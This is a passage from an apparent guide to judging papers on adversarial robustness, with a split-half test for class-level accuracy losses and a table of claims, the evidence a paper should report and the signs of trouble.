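Another method is to split the test images in half, find the 50 classes that lose the most accuracy on the first half, and check whether they still lose accuracy on the second. If the losses were due to chance, those classes should do about as well as the rest on the second half.

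### Judging a paper

| Claim | What the paper should report | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images raised robust accuracy | A real-only run with the same network, initial weights, updates and attack steps | A baseline from another paper, or training length only in undefined epochs |
| Generated images are worth the compute | The best photographs-only result at the same ε and input size | A comparison only with a weak baseline |
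| The classifier is robust | AutoAttack accuracy, the norm, ε and the number of test images | Only a PGD score, or no ε |
| A small gain is real | A paired interval on the same images and the spread over several runs | A one-point gain on 5,000 images, with only the spread over runs |
| The gain carries over to new photographs | The gain on photographs that the generator never trained on | A much larger gain on the standard test images |
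| The classifier resists other attacks | Results for ℓ2, a larger ε and corrupted images | Only the attack used in training |
| The gain is shared across classes | Robust accuracy for groups of related classes on all 50,000 images | Only an average, or single-class scores from 5,000 images |
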